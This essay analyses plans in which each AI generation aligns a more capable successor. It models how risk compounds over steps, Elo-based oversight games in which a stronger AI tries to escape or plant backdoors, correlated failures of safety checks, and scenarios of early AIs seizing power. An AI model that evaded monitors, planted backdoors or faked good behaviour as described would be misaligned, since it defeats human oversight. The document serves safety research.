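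The model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three. Lifland raised these to the 30% and 60% above, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of this stage than on when it will begin. The model's makers found four definitions useful, but that number may have little to do with how many AIs a company would build.

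Another approach is to count improvements in software efficiency, meaning how much less computing power an AI needs for the same performance. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in research for the organisation Forethought, used this trend to estimate how far AI could improve through better software alone. A chain built on their approach might count each tenfold gain in efficiency as a step, so n would depend on how many such gains remain before software reaches its limits. If computing power also grew along the way, this count would miss some of the steps. The AI Futures Project notes that its own model can include such growth.

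Aschenbrenner's 2024 account uses a similar unit, the order of magnitude, or tenfold increase. He writes that at each one, developers will need extremely high confidence that their alignment methods will work at the next. The decade's worth of progress he expects contains five steps if AI normally advances by half an order of magnitude per year, and ten if it advances by one. He also expects approving each new generation of superintelligence to become as serious a decision as launching a military operation. It is easier to imagine developers making such a decision five times than 60 times.

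### Does the chain have to reach the top?

All these counts assume that AIs approve their successors in the same way throughout the chain. They might not have to, if Armstrong was right that a successful chain would need only one or two steps before the AIs could solve the remaining problem another way. Clymer also expects later AIs to find better methods, and suggests that these could include a formally verified way to pass an AI's properties on to its successor.

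Like Yudkowsky's proofs, a method of that kind would replace many separate risks with one shared risk that the method is flawed. Suppose the first two steps each have a 2% chance of failing, and the method they produce has a 5% chance of being wrong but never fails if it is right. The total risk is 1 − 0.98² × 0.95, or about 8.8%, however many generations follow. So a short chain helps much only if the method that ends it is reliable, and the AIs that propose the method would probably have to judge that themselves. Aschenbrenner accepts that a simple, once-and-for-all solution may exist, but his best guess is that developers will have to muddle through with many partial ones.

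The AIs might also have several years to look for a solution. In a discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter argued that a few years with AIs near human level would let people study them, use them for alignment research and have them strengthen defences against superintelligence. He thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely. Another commenter gave a 60% chance that AIs will mostly not scheme until somewhat after they surpass top human experts at nearly everything, and around a 35% chance that this happens and people also successfully hand alignment work to those AIs. These are personal guesses, but they show how much of the optimism about short chains depends on having time at the start.

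MIRI argues that AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long. Within about a year, Go AIs went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of how people play and surpassed every human after three days. MIRI also points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that connecting ten times as many chips can give an AI ten times as much computing power. As AIs improve, they can also speed up their own improvement.

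Progress was not always so fast. When a critic of the essay cited chess and Go as counterexamples, a commenter who supported its basic point conceded that chess programs were comparable to human players by the mid-1960s but took about 40 years to become far better. The same commenter counted about eight years from the first Go programs that could be said to play at all to AlphaGo Zero. Another reply to the critics was that even with gradual progress, there is one moment when an AI first becomes powerful enough to overcome its overseers, and that experience with weaker AIs may not show what it will do then. If so, even a chain with very few steps would include that moment.

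These historical cases bear on how fast AI will improve, but they don't show that AIs must align their successors at every step. MIRI's argument is a problem for the short chain mainly because other developers may not wait. If the second generation needs two years to find a reliable method, a company that keeps building in the meantime adds unplanned steps. A short chain is enough only if the early AIs can solve the problem and their developers and competitors pause long enough to let them. MIRI doubts that any of this will go well and calls for governments to keep companies from building superintelligence.

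A chain could also end early if an AI declined to continue it. People usually assume that an AI would improve itself if it could, because greater capability helps with almost any goal, but Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this is substantially less likely. If he is right, a misaligned AI might be less eager to build something more powerful than itself. But in the plan, AIs build successors because people have asked them to, so a cautious AI would end the chain only if its developers accepted its refusal. Salib also acknowledges that humans might create dangerous superintelligence without help from AIs.

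Most of these counts fall between 1 and 60 for systems that companies train and approve as whole models. The table shows the largest ε that would keep the total risk at 5%. The first row leaves out the risk from the method that ends the chain.

| What counts as a step | Main assumption | n | Largest ε for a 5% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handover before AIs find another method (Armstrong, 2018) | The early AIs solve the rest | 1–2 | 5%–2.5% |
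| A named generation in *AI 2027* (April 2025) | The chain runs from Agent-3 to Agent-5 | 2 | 2.5% |
| A flagship model (2026 pace) | The climb takes one to three years, or a decade's worth of progress | 1–9 | 5%–0.57% |
| A capability level in the AI Futures Project's model (December 2025) | Each generation moves up one level | 4 | 1.3% |
| A tenfold gain (Aschenbrenner, 2024) | A decade's worth of progress, at half to one order of magnitude a year | 5–10 | 1.0%–0.51% |
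| A doubling of task length (Clymer, 2025) | From 3 months to between 50 and 1,000 years | 8–12 | 0.64%–0.43% |
| A smaller model update (2026 pace) | The climb takes one to three years, or a decade's worth of progress | 6–60 | 0.85%–0.085% |
| A daily update | The AI learns continuously for a year | 365 | 0.014% |
| A rewrite of goal-related code | One in a million of a billion rewrites | 1,000 | 0.005% |
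| Any rewrite (Yudkowsky) | Every change could corrupt the AI's goals | 1 billion | 5 in 100 billion |

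## Do smaller steps lower the total risk?

Developers can partly choose the number of steps, because it depends on how far each generation jumps ahead of the last. A commenter under Armstrong's 2018 post argued that an AI may not be capable enough to assess a much stronger successor, which is a reason to take many small steps. But if each step preserves alignment with a probability of, say, 99.9%, the commenter added, every extra step lowers the chance that alignment survives them all. The commenter compared this to the engineering lesson that a system with more moving parts is more likely to fail.

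Smaller steps lower the total risk only if each step is safer by enough to make up for the extra steps. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps, so the risk per step must fall by more than half.

### Risk per unit of progress

Let D be the total gain in capability that the chain has to make, s the gain at each step, and ε(s) the chance that a step of size s fails. The chain then has n = D/s steps, and the shortcut for small total risks gives:

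cumulative failure probability ≈ n × ε(s) = D × ε(s)/s

Developers can't do much about D, which depends on where the chain starts and ends, so they can lower the total risk only by lowering ε(s)/s, the risk per unit of progress. This also holds when the total risk is large, because the more accurate formula, 1 − e^(−nε), increases with this ratio too.

Here is the total risk for D = 10 under four assumptions about how ε depends on s. In a chain of ten steps, each step has size 1.

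| Risk of a step of size s | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × s² | 9.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 × s | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 × √s | 9.6% | 16% | 27% | 63% |
| 0.001 + 0.01 × s² | 10.5% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 63% |

In the first row, ε falls faster than s, so taking smaller steps can bring the total risk as close to zero as we like. This could happen if an AI understands a slightly better successor almost as well as it understands itself, but its understanding drops quickly as the gap widens.

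In the second row, ε is proportional to s, and splitting the distance changes almost nothing. This happens if the risk comes from thresholds the chain has to cross anyway. For example, a commenter under Clymer's post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argued that an AI able to do a year of research would probably be a general reasoner and could therefore ask why it is doing the research. If a chain has to cross ten such thresholds, each with a 1% risk, the total risk is 9.6% whether one generation crosses all ten or ten generations cross one each. With a hundred generations, 90 would cross no threshold and add no risk.

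In the third row, ε falls more slowly than s, so smaller steps raise the total risk. In the extreme case, every new generation carries the same risk, however little it improves on the last, and taking the fewest possible steps is safest.

The last row combines a risk that depends on step size with a floor of 0.1% for every step, whatever its size. A floor seems likely because each generation requires a new training run and a new decision to approve the result, and either can go wrong even when the successor is hardly better than its builder. The floor accounts for less than half of the total risk when steps are large, and almost all of it when they are very small.

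If a step of size s has a risk of a + b × s², the risk per unit of progress is a/s + b × s. This is lowest when the two terms are equal, at s = √(a/b). With a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, the best step size is about 0.32, so 10 units of progress take 32 steps, with a total risk of about 6%. The total risk is only slightly higher, about 6.8%, with either 20 or 50 steps.

At the best step size, the total risk is about 2D × √(ab). To halve it, developers would have to cut the floor to a quarter of its current level and take steps half as large. If they took smaller steps without lowering the floor, the total would rise.

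### Dividing the time for checking

So far we have assumed that the risk of a step depends only on its size, but it probably also depends on how long the builder spends checking. If competition leaves one year for the whole chain, each of 10 generations gets about five weeks of checking, while each of 60 generations gets about six days.

Having less time to check each step isn't necessarily a problem, because a smaller change should take less time to check. Suppose the risk ε of a step of size s is proportional to s² divided by the checking time. With ten times as many steps, s² is a hundred times smaller, but each step gets a tenth of the time, so ε falls only tenfold. Ten times as many steps at a tenth of the risk gives the same total risk, whatever the step size. If each generation also needs some fixed amount of time, for example to finish a training run, smaller steps leave less time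 for checking and raise the total risk.

The partial answer in Clymer's post is that AIs would do much more work in the same period. He suggests that one year of automated research might be worth more than ten years of human research, and that the AIs might help arrange a domestic or international pause to gain that year. He concedes that this would help less if alignment research is mostly serial, with each result depending on the one before it.

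Developers might also narrow the capability gap between overseer and successor without adding steps. Supporters of the plan have argued online that a new model is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so the predecessor could instil the right aims early and then keep them in place. This works only if the aims survive the last part of training, when the new model becomes more capable than its overseer.

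The steps don't have to be the same size either. A participant in the old debates about Christiano's plan hoped that a chain of aligned AIs would slow down or stop when training the next generation threatened to break the chain. The AIs would then take the smallest steps where those help most, provided they recognise the danger before they build the successor.

### A model of nested oversight

These curves for ε(s) are only illustrations. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) derive a curve by modeling each act of oversight as a game between an overseer (the "Guard") and a stronger AI that tries to get past it (the "Houdini").

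They rate both sides with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' scores predicts who will win. The overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's score − overseer's score)/400))

Equal scores give the overseer a 50% chance. A lead of 200 points gives it about 76%, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

The researchers used each AI's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, as its general ability score. Each AI also has two scores for each game, one as the overseer and one as the opponent. The researchers assumed that a game score stays flat until an AI is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and goes flat again when more ability no longer helps.

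The researchers tested this assumption by asking language models to write programs that play a counting game, in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a total and the one who reaches 21 wins. The programs' scores followed the expected pattern and levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy, although the scores for some of the weaker models did not fit the pattern well.

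In the nested version, each AI that loses to its overseer becomes the overseer in the next game, and the games move up to the target in equal steps. The chance that the chain succeeds is the product of the overseer's chances of winning each game.

The simplest case is one where the game scores on both sides rise by one point for every point of general ability. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final target, so that each of the n steps has size s = D/n. Let A be the overseer's advantage at equal ability, or the number of points by which it would lead an opponent exactly as capable as itself. In each game the opponent is s points more capable, so the overseer leads by A − s, and the formula becomes:

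chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((s − A)/400))]ⁿ

Suppose the gap is 1,000 points and the overseer's advantage is 800. With a single step, the opponent's extra 1,000 points leave the overseer trailing by 200, and the plan fails about 76% of the time. With six steps, the overseer leads by 633 points in each game and loses only 2.5% of them, so the total risk is about 14%. With 20 steps, it loses only 1.3% of games, but it has to win all 20, and the total risk rises to about 23%.

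The model therefore has a floor. An overseer with an 800-point advantage still loses to an equally capable opponent about once in 101 games, so the risk per step can't fall below about 1%, however small the step is. The height of the floor depends only on A, and it makes a large difference to the total. For a gap of 1,000 points, the formula gives these chances of failure:

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | Best number of steps | 20 steps |
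|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 99.7% | 99.7% (1 step) | practically 100% |
| 400 points | 97% | 75% (5 steps) | 92% |
| 800 points | 76% | 14% (6 steps) | 23% |
| 1,200 points | 24% | 1.6% (6 steps) | 2.6% |

The best number of steps hardly changes between the last three rows because the best step size, s, barely depends on the advantage, A, when A is large. The overseer then loses each game with a probability of about 10^((s − A)/400), which is about 10^(−A/400) × e^(s/174) because 400/ln 10 is about 174. The risk per unit of progress is therefore proportional to e^(s/174)/s. Setting the derivative of its logarithm, s/174 − ln s, to zero gives 1/174 = 1/s, so the risk is lowest with steps of about 174 points.

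The rule doesn't depend on A because A multiplies the risk of every step size by the same factor. For a gap of 1,000 points, the rule gives 5.8 steps, which rounds to the six in the example. Engels and colleagues state the same result as a number of steps, D × ln(10)/400, and check it for a gap of 1,500 points, where the rule gives 8.6 steps and their numerical search found nine.

At the best step size, each step is about 2.7 times as risky as the floor, so the total risk is about 2.7 × (D/174) × 10^(−A/400), where D is the capability gap and A is the overseer's advantage, both in points. To hold the total to 5% over a 1,000-point gap, the overseer would need an advantage of about 1,000 points, enough to beat an equally capable opponent 99.7% of the time.

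### When a single step is best

Splitting the gap doesn't help if the overseer has no advantage at equal ability. Suppose A is zero and the gap is 800 points. With one step, the odds are 100 to 1 against the overseer, so it succeeds once in 101 attempts. With two equal steps, the odds are 10 to 1 against it in each game, so it wins each game once in 11 attempts and both games once in 121. The odds in the two games multiply to the original 100 to 1, but the overseer does slightly worse because there is a second game it can lose.

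If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, it benefits from that advantage in every game, so extra steps do even more harm. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when the two sides are exactly equal and when the opponent's advantage is extremely large. Their numerical results suggest the same for advantages in between, and the argument from odds covers those cases too. But even one step almost certainly ends in failure, so an overseer that loses most games against its equals should not approve a more capable successor at all.

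In the opposite case, the final opponent has the same game score but higher general ability. Oversight then gets easier, a result the researchers call counter-intuitive. An AI now needs more general ability to reach that score, so opponents at every lower level of ability must be weaker at the game. This gives the overseer a larger advantage over an opponent of equal ability, and the chain has more room to climb in small steps.

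They also consider developers running whole chains repeatedly. If each chain has the same chance of ending in a permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control shrinks with every chain, as it does with every step inside one. At the worked example's 14% risk per chain, a loss of control would become more likely than not by the fifth chain.

### Results from four games

To measure the overseer's advantage, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games that stand in for real oversight. They fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate the chance of success over a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each game.

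| Game | What the overseer does | Which side gains more from general ability | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two AIs is arguing for the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Works with other villagers to identify a hidden enemy among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Reviews a program to find out whether another AI has planted a hidden fault | Opponent | 10.0% |
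| Wargames | Tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario about a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the gap grows. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the debate figure is also less encouraging than it looks. Still, debate showed a pattern the researchers would like oversight methods to have. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters won no more often. On the fourth, neither judges nor debaters improved much.

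In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, and the villagers improved faster. In Wargames, the overseer improved but the escaping AI did not, possibly because all the models tried similar strategies. The researchers tightened the rules to see whether ability would then help the escaping AI, but this made little difference. When the overseer gains more from general ability, its advantage grows along the chain, so the best number of steps rises with the gap.

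Backdoor Code is the worrying case, because more capable models gained much more as attackers than as reviewers. Reviewers had the advantage at low levels of ability, where two steps were sometimes best, but attackers had it at high levels, where one step was best. The more capable attackers did better only because they were more likely to produce a fault that worked at all. Reviewers caught their working faults about as often as a weaker model's. The attackers' gains may therefore level off once every model can reliably produce a working fault, but the estimates assume that the trends continue.

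All the estimates go well beyond the data. The weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart in general ability, so none of the games covered a 400-point gap. The games took place between February and April 2025, and the most capable player was a version of GPT-4o. Engels and colleagues also measured only single steps and multiplied the results, though real steps may depend on one another. They also note that the games are simpler than real oversight, that Chatbot Arena scores measure ability imperfectly, and that the models misbehaved because a prompt told them to. A model that acquired deceptive aims in training might act differently.

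The model also differs from a chain of AI generations in two ways, which push the estimate in opposite directions. First, it assumes that every successor is trying to defeat oversight. If only one in ten did so, the six-step example would fail less than 2% of the time, rather than 14%. Second, it treats an AI that has lost the game as fit to oversee the next one, but catching an AI's bad behaviour doesn't give it good aims. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a later paper that cites the study, describes one way that oversight might also improve an AI's aims. If a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could be used to improve the stronger one. The four games involved no training, so they provide no evidence about how well this would work.

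Later experiments have used stronger models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested whether smaller models can hold a larger model's rate of misaligned behaviour at a chosen level. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, copies of GPT-5.4-mini oversaw GPT-5.4. For a 5% target, the actual rate was 7.1% with one overseer and 6.4% with two. For a 20% target, the rates were 21.4% and 20.7%. The actual rate exceeded every target, by at most 2.2 percentage points.

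This suggests that weaker overseers can make a risk fairly predictable and that a second overseer at the same step helps a little. It doesn't give a value for ε, because the rates measure behaviour on coding tasks, not the chance of building a misaligned successor.

### Do many small shifts replace one large one?

Clymer's argument for small steps is about the situations the AIs face, not the odds in any one game. Developers train an AI in situations where it can do little harm, and it may behave differently in situations unlike those. Researchers call this change in situation a distribution shift. Putting an AI in charge of an autonomous army straight after training would be an extreme one. Clymer claims in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* that a chain of AIs never has to face a shift that large, because each generation only has to align a successor slightly more capable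 than itself.

Clymer anticipates the objection that this only splits one extreme shift into many small ones and hides the problem. He answers that as AIs become more capable and do more work, humans find that work harder to evaluate, but the AIs also supply more labour for evaluating it. When a commenter asked how humans could oversee AI alignment research, Clymer gave the example of superintelligences building Dyson spheres, vast structures that would collect a star's energy. Humans couldn't check the work, but a slightly weaker superintelligence could. Humans would need to know only whether that overseer was aligned, which depends on whether the AI that trained it was aligned, and so on back to an AI near human level.

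Clymer also addresses the worry that AIs early in the chain might already be able to seize power. He accepts that they might, for example by training their successors to obey them. But they would have to disobey instructions during a research task much like the ones they trained on, and he thinks an AI with a reasonably robust tendency to follow instructions wouldn't do that. By contrast, he thinks nobody can be confident about how an AI would behave if it suddenly had an army and orders to do what it thinks best.

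In the Elo model, Clymer's claim about labour amounts to saying that overseers gain at least as much from general ability as their opponents do. In the six-step example, where the overseer starts with an 800-point advantage, the chain fails 14% of the time if both sides gain equally, 27% if opponents gain 1.2 points for every point the overseers gain, and 8% if opponents gain only 0.8. The overseers gained more in three of the four games that Engels and colleagues tested, which supports Clymer, but the exception, code review, may be closer to what an AI does when it inspects its successor. The games also varied the overseers' capability, not the amount of labour they put in.

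Even if Clymer is right that steps don't get riskier as the chain goes on, each step may still carry some risk. When he wrote that whether one AI is aligned reduces to whether its trainer was, a commenter replied that it does so "with some loss". If alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step, an eight-step chain fails about 15% of the time and a 12-step chain about 22%. Clymer's claim would keep the risk per step, ε, constant along the chain, but smaller steps lower the total risk only if ε also falls faster than the step size, s.

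The same commenter doubted that a series of small steps always exists. If alignment had a simple core, an AI that had it could keep it as it grew. But many people who favour gradual oversight expect to remove misbehaviour bit by bit, and the commenter argued that alignment would then consist of handling ten thousand separate cases correctly. An AI that keeps to accounting rules may have learned little that helps it oversee one running an enormous construction project. According to the commenter, defenders of gradual oversight reply that an intermediate step can always make the leap smaller. The commenter's counterexample was an AI that has learned to stop language models from offending people and then has to judge whether a new drug will harm patients, with no obvious intermediate task between the two.

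Different levels of capability may also bring different kinds of problem. Current systems sometimes invent answers to questions they can't answer, and some researchers think they can detect this by tracking whether a system believes it knows the answer. The commenter thought this would make an AI a better overseer in general but hardly help it with the next problem, such as a system that flatters its users. If each new problem needs its own solution, the risk comes from the problems, and smaller steps would spread the same problems over more generations, as in the case where ε is proportional to s. Smaller steps might still give an overseer more time to notice each problem before the next one arrives.

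The commenter also compared the plan to computer security. Programmers constantly fix security holes, but they also add features that create new places for holes, and decades of patching have not brought the number of holes steadily towards zero. The comparison suggests that more labour for oversight doesn't guarantee a lower ε, because the system being overseen grows too. It is weaker evidence that ε must rise, because software companies usually choose to ship new features before every hole is fixed, whereas a careful generation of AI could wait before building the next.

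Another objection is that more labour won't help if all of it goes into judging appearances. A commenter recalled an early experiment in which human raters rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball. The hand learned to look as if it was holding the ball, because this was easier and the raters couldn't see the difference. Arguments about whether an alignment plan will work could fool an overseer in the same way. Overseers who share a blind spot would all approve the same bad argument, so adding more of them lowers the risk only if some notice what the others miss.

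In the book that Clymer's post answers, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the chain can't begin with a small step. They think an AI of merely human level could not solve alignment, and that one able to solve it would have to exceed humanity's geniuses, which would already make it too dangerous to trust. If so, the first step has to be large, and no later choice of step size makes up for it. Clymer thinks the first step needs only agents that humans can trust with one-year research tasks, perhaps thousands of them working together, which might collectively be smarter than any genius. He doesn't think a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over, but this argument depends on having one trustworthy researcher to copy.

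## Are failures at different steps independent?

The 63% total risk from a 1% risk at each of 100 steps assumes that failures are independent, so developers learn nothing about the next step from success at one. This would be true if each generation could fail only through bad luck in its own training run. Even if developers agree before the chain starts that each step has a 1% chance of failing, the total risk could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on why steps fail.

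Now suppose the only danger is a mistake in the training method that every generation uses. There is a 1% chance that the mistake exists, and if it does, it ruins every step. Judged in advance, each step still has a 1% chance of failing, but the failures all occur in the same chains. Out of 1,000 chains, on average ten fail at the first step and 990 never fail, so the chance that a chain fails is 1% whether it has 100 steps or a million.

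In practice, developers wouldn't know the failure rate. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a Beta distribution. Beta(1, 99), for example, has an average of 1%, with about a 9% chance that the true rate is below 0.1% and about a 5% chance that it is above 3%. It is equivalent to a record of one failure in 100 steps, so after 100 more successful steps the record is one failure in 200, and the expected risk of the next step falls from 1% to 0.5%. The chance that n steps all succeed is 99/(99 + n), so the total risk over 100 steps is about 50%. The true rate in any one chain never changes. The expected risk falls because most of the riskier chains fail within those 100 steps, so a chain that survives is probably one of the safer ones.

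| How the steps are related | Risk of step 101, if the first 100 succeed | Total over 10 steps | Total over 100 steps | Total over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| Uncertain rate, Beta(1, 99) | 0.5% | 9.2% | 50% | 91% |
| One shared flaw | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Successful steps can also raise the risk of the next one. Suppose that exactly one of the 100 steps will produce an AI that is able and willing to overpower its overseers, and nobody knows which. Each step has a 1% chance of being that one, but the chain is certain to fail. After 50 steps without a failure, the fatal step must be one of the remaining 50, so the risk of the next step has doubled to 2%. This is an extreme case of the worry that experience with weak AIs won't show what the first sufficiently powerful one will do.

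### When a clean record misleads

Developers can learn from past success only if they recognise failures when they happen. If their checks catch half of all failures, then under the same Beta(1, 99) estimate, a chain whose first 100 steps all looked clean has about a 25% chance of having already failed. If the checks catch nothing, the clean record is uninformative and the chance is still 50%.

A real chain could do worse than this, because a failed AI may be the one that checks its successor. Every passed check after the first hidden failure would then come from an unreliable checker. Some flaws, such as the excessive energy use in the example put to Armstrong, also do no visible harm until the AI is much more powerful.

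It also matters whether a team prevented earlier problems or fixed them afterwards. In an online discussion of AI risk, one commenter argued that a team that has noticed and fixed three problems in a row has given us less reason to expect it to prevent the fourth than a team that prevented all three. Both teams could report that their latest model has no known faults.

### One flaw or many

Yudkowsky made his argument about a billion rewrites in a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post that criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). The debate had begun by January 2013. One participant objected that failures in a self-modifying system cannot be independent, because either the design has a flaw that corrupts its modifications fairly often or it doesn't. On this view, if modifications 3, 4, 5 and 7 go wrong, the flaw certainly exists, and if the first ten go well,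 it becomes less likely.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the design has a flaw that spoils one modification in ten. The average risk per modification is 1%, but the chance of at least one failure in 100 modifications is about 10%, because nine designs in ten are sound. After ten clean modifications, the chance that the flaw exists falls from 10% to 3.7%. If the flaw instead spoils one modification in 1,000, that chance falls only to 9.9%. The commenter also said that clean results reveal little about flaws that rarely cause failures.

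Risks can still compound, but the objection shows that nobody should multiply a guessed rate by itself without asking where the guess came from. Yudkowsky wrote of a "conditionally independent" chance of failure, meaning a chance that remains at each step even when all the earlier steps have gone well. A permanent flaw can produce such a chance. In another exchange, a participant imagined a well-intentioned AI that goes wrong on 1% of the questions people could ask it, in no pattern anyone can see. The flaw is there from the start, but each new question carries its own 1% risk, so the total risk grows with every question.

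Some facts, such as whether a method is sound, are the same for the whole chain, while some events happen anew at each step. Uncertainty about the shared facts makes failures cluster in the same chains.

### Proving that a successor is safe

MIRI's idea was to move as much of the risk as possible into facts that are settled once. Each AI would act, including by building a successor, only when it could prove from a fixed set of axioms that the action served its goal. *tiling agents*, a LessWrong encyclopedia entry, explains that if all the AIs share the same axioms, an AI can trust its successors by proving that whatever they conclude will be true. The axioms would be the only shared risk, as in Yudkowsky's proposal for rewrites. Yudkowsky suspected that even a solution without theorems would need similar properties.

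The idea stalled on a problem in logic. Suppose A₁ wants to build A₂, which will also act only on proofs. A₁ can't check A₂'s future actions one by one, because A₂ is more capable and will face situations that A₁ hasn't foreseen. It needs a general argument:

1. A₂ will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever A₂ proves is true.
3. So whatever A₂ does will be safe.

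A₂ uses the same axioms as A₁, so to establish line 2, A₁ would have to prove that whatever its own proof system proves is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, if a system can prove that a statement is true whenever the system can prove it, then the system can prove the statement. A system that could do this for every statement could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. A₁ could avoid it by using stronger axioms than A₂, but each later AI would then need weaker axioms than the one that built it, so the chain would lose reasoning power at every step.

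There were partial solutions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling agents contains two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. It also proposes letting the second agent think but not act. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. But a chain meant to hand over responsibility can't permanently keep its successors from acting.

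Proof was also becoming less suited to the AI of the time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that the field's recent successes came from shifting away from logic towards statistical learning. A trained neural network has no readable rules that could be used to prove anything about its aims.

Some later work keeps the logic and tries to avoid the obstacle. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an AI can reason reliably about its own improved versions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself, and offers two replacements that remain consistent. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that progress in software verification and language models makes it worth once again requiring proofs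 for self-modifications. Such proofs could help with the program code around a model, but they would not show what goals the trained model has.

Other researchers don't require certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* studies "heuristic estimators", procedures that make a best guess from arguments short of proof and revise it when given a better argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to them, so such a procedure might be able to trust itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with a similar observation, that the obstacle doesn't affect agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong had no positive results, and they sketch some basic ones for agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome. The goal in *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with this research, is to find properties that no self-modification will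 remove if both predecessor and successor have them.

It's unclear whether this kind of trust would do what MIRI wanted. If each AI is 99.9% sure of its successor for reasons specific to that successor, the remaining doubts still compound. They amount to a single risk only if they all concern the same assumption.

Wu and colleagues propose statistical tests in place of the proofs in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Their error budget holds even when failures are related, but only while the verifier stays fixed. So far they have tried the scheme on a real learning system with only two attempted changes. It accepted one, to an image classifier, and rejected the other. They also report that SEA, a July 2026 framework that builds on theirs, has no proof that its parts stay safe in combination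 when the system's own changes alter the conditions it faces.

Even a proof that seemed successful would leave one risk shared by every step, which is that the proof is wrong, and that risk might not be small. A cryptography researcher in the 2013 debate recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. The post that started the debate also pointed out that a provably safe design still has to be implemented, and nobody has proved the implementation safe.

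### Checks that fail together

For a given average risk per step, correlation between failures at different steps lowers the total risk of failure. Correlation between failures of the checks within a single step raises it. A careful builder would put each successor through several checks, and a bad successor gets through only if every check misses it. The more the checks have in common, the less each extra one reduces the risk.

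Dung and Mai (2026) give the two extremes in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

Reliability engineers have a simple model for the range in between. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β (beta) of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components at once, such as a flood or a shared design error. The rest are independent. (This β has nothing to do with the Beta distribution above.) If each of m checks misses a bad successor with probability q, the chance that all of them miss it is about:

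βq + ((1 − β)q)ᵐ

The second term shrinks quickly as the builder adds checks, but the first stays the same. More elaborate models use separate fractions for causes that disable two components, three components and so on.

Suppose each step has a 10% chance of producing a bad successor, and each check misses 10% of bad successors. If any check catches a bad successor, the builder replaces it with a good one.

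| Checks at each step | Chance that all miss a bad successor | Risk per step | Total over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 1% | 63% |
| Three, independent | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Three, β = 10% | 1.07% | 0.11% | 10% |
| Ten, β = 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Three that always fail together | 10% | 1% | 63% |

With β at 10%, going from three checks to ten hardly helps. Engineers usually deal with common causes by diversifying, for example by using equipment that works on different physical principles. Adding a weak check of a new kind can reduce missed failures more than adding a strong check of the old kind. If the existing check misses 10% of bad successors, adding a check that misses 5%, all of which the existing check also misses, leaves 5% undetected. Adding an unrelated check that misses 30% leaves 3%.

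Nobody has measured β for methods of aligning AI, but Dung and Mai list where the overlap might lie. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique could fail. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision all turned out to be vulnerable to the same five:

- AI capabilities become very high or jump suddenly.
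- AIs learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Narrow training on something bad, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Checking a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

One explanation for why safety techniques fail in overlapping ways is that they share a recipe, in which a model learns most of its abilities from a huge body of text and developers then adjust its behaviour. In one experiment, human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training together failed to remove a planted fault that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger.

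A better pair is representation engineering, which finds and adjusts the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and debate between AIs. Only the last of the five conditions threatens both. That condition threatens six of the seven techniques, so it is the most obvious candidate for a common cause of failure.

Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. They assess whether a condition could defeat a technique, but don't estimate how likely that is. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, the predecessor of the chain plan. In their summary table they list it as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

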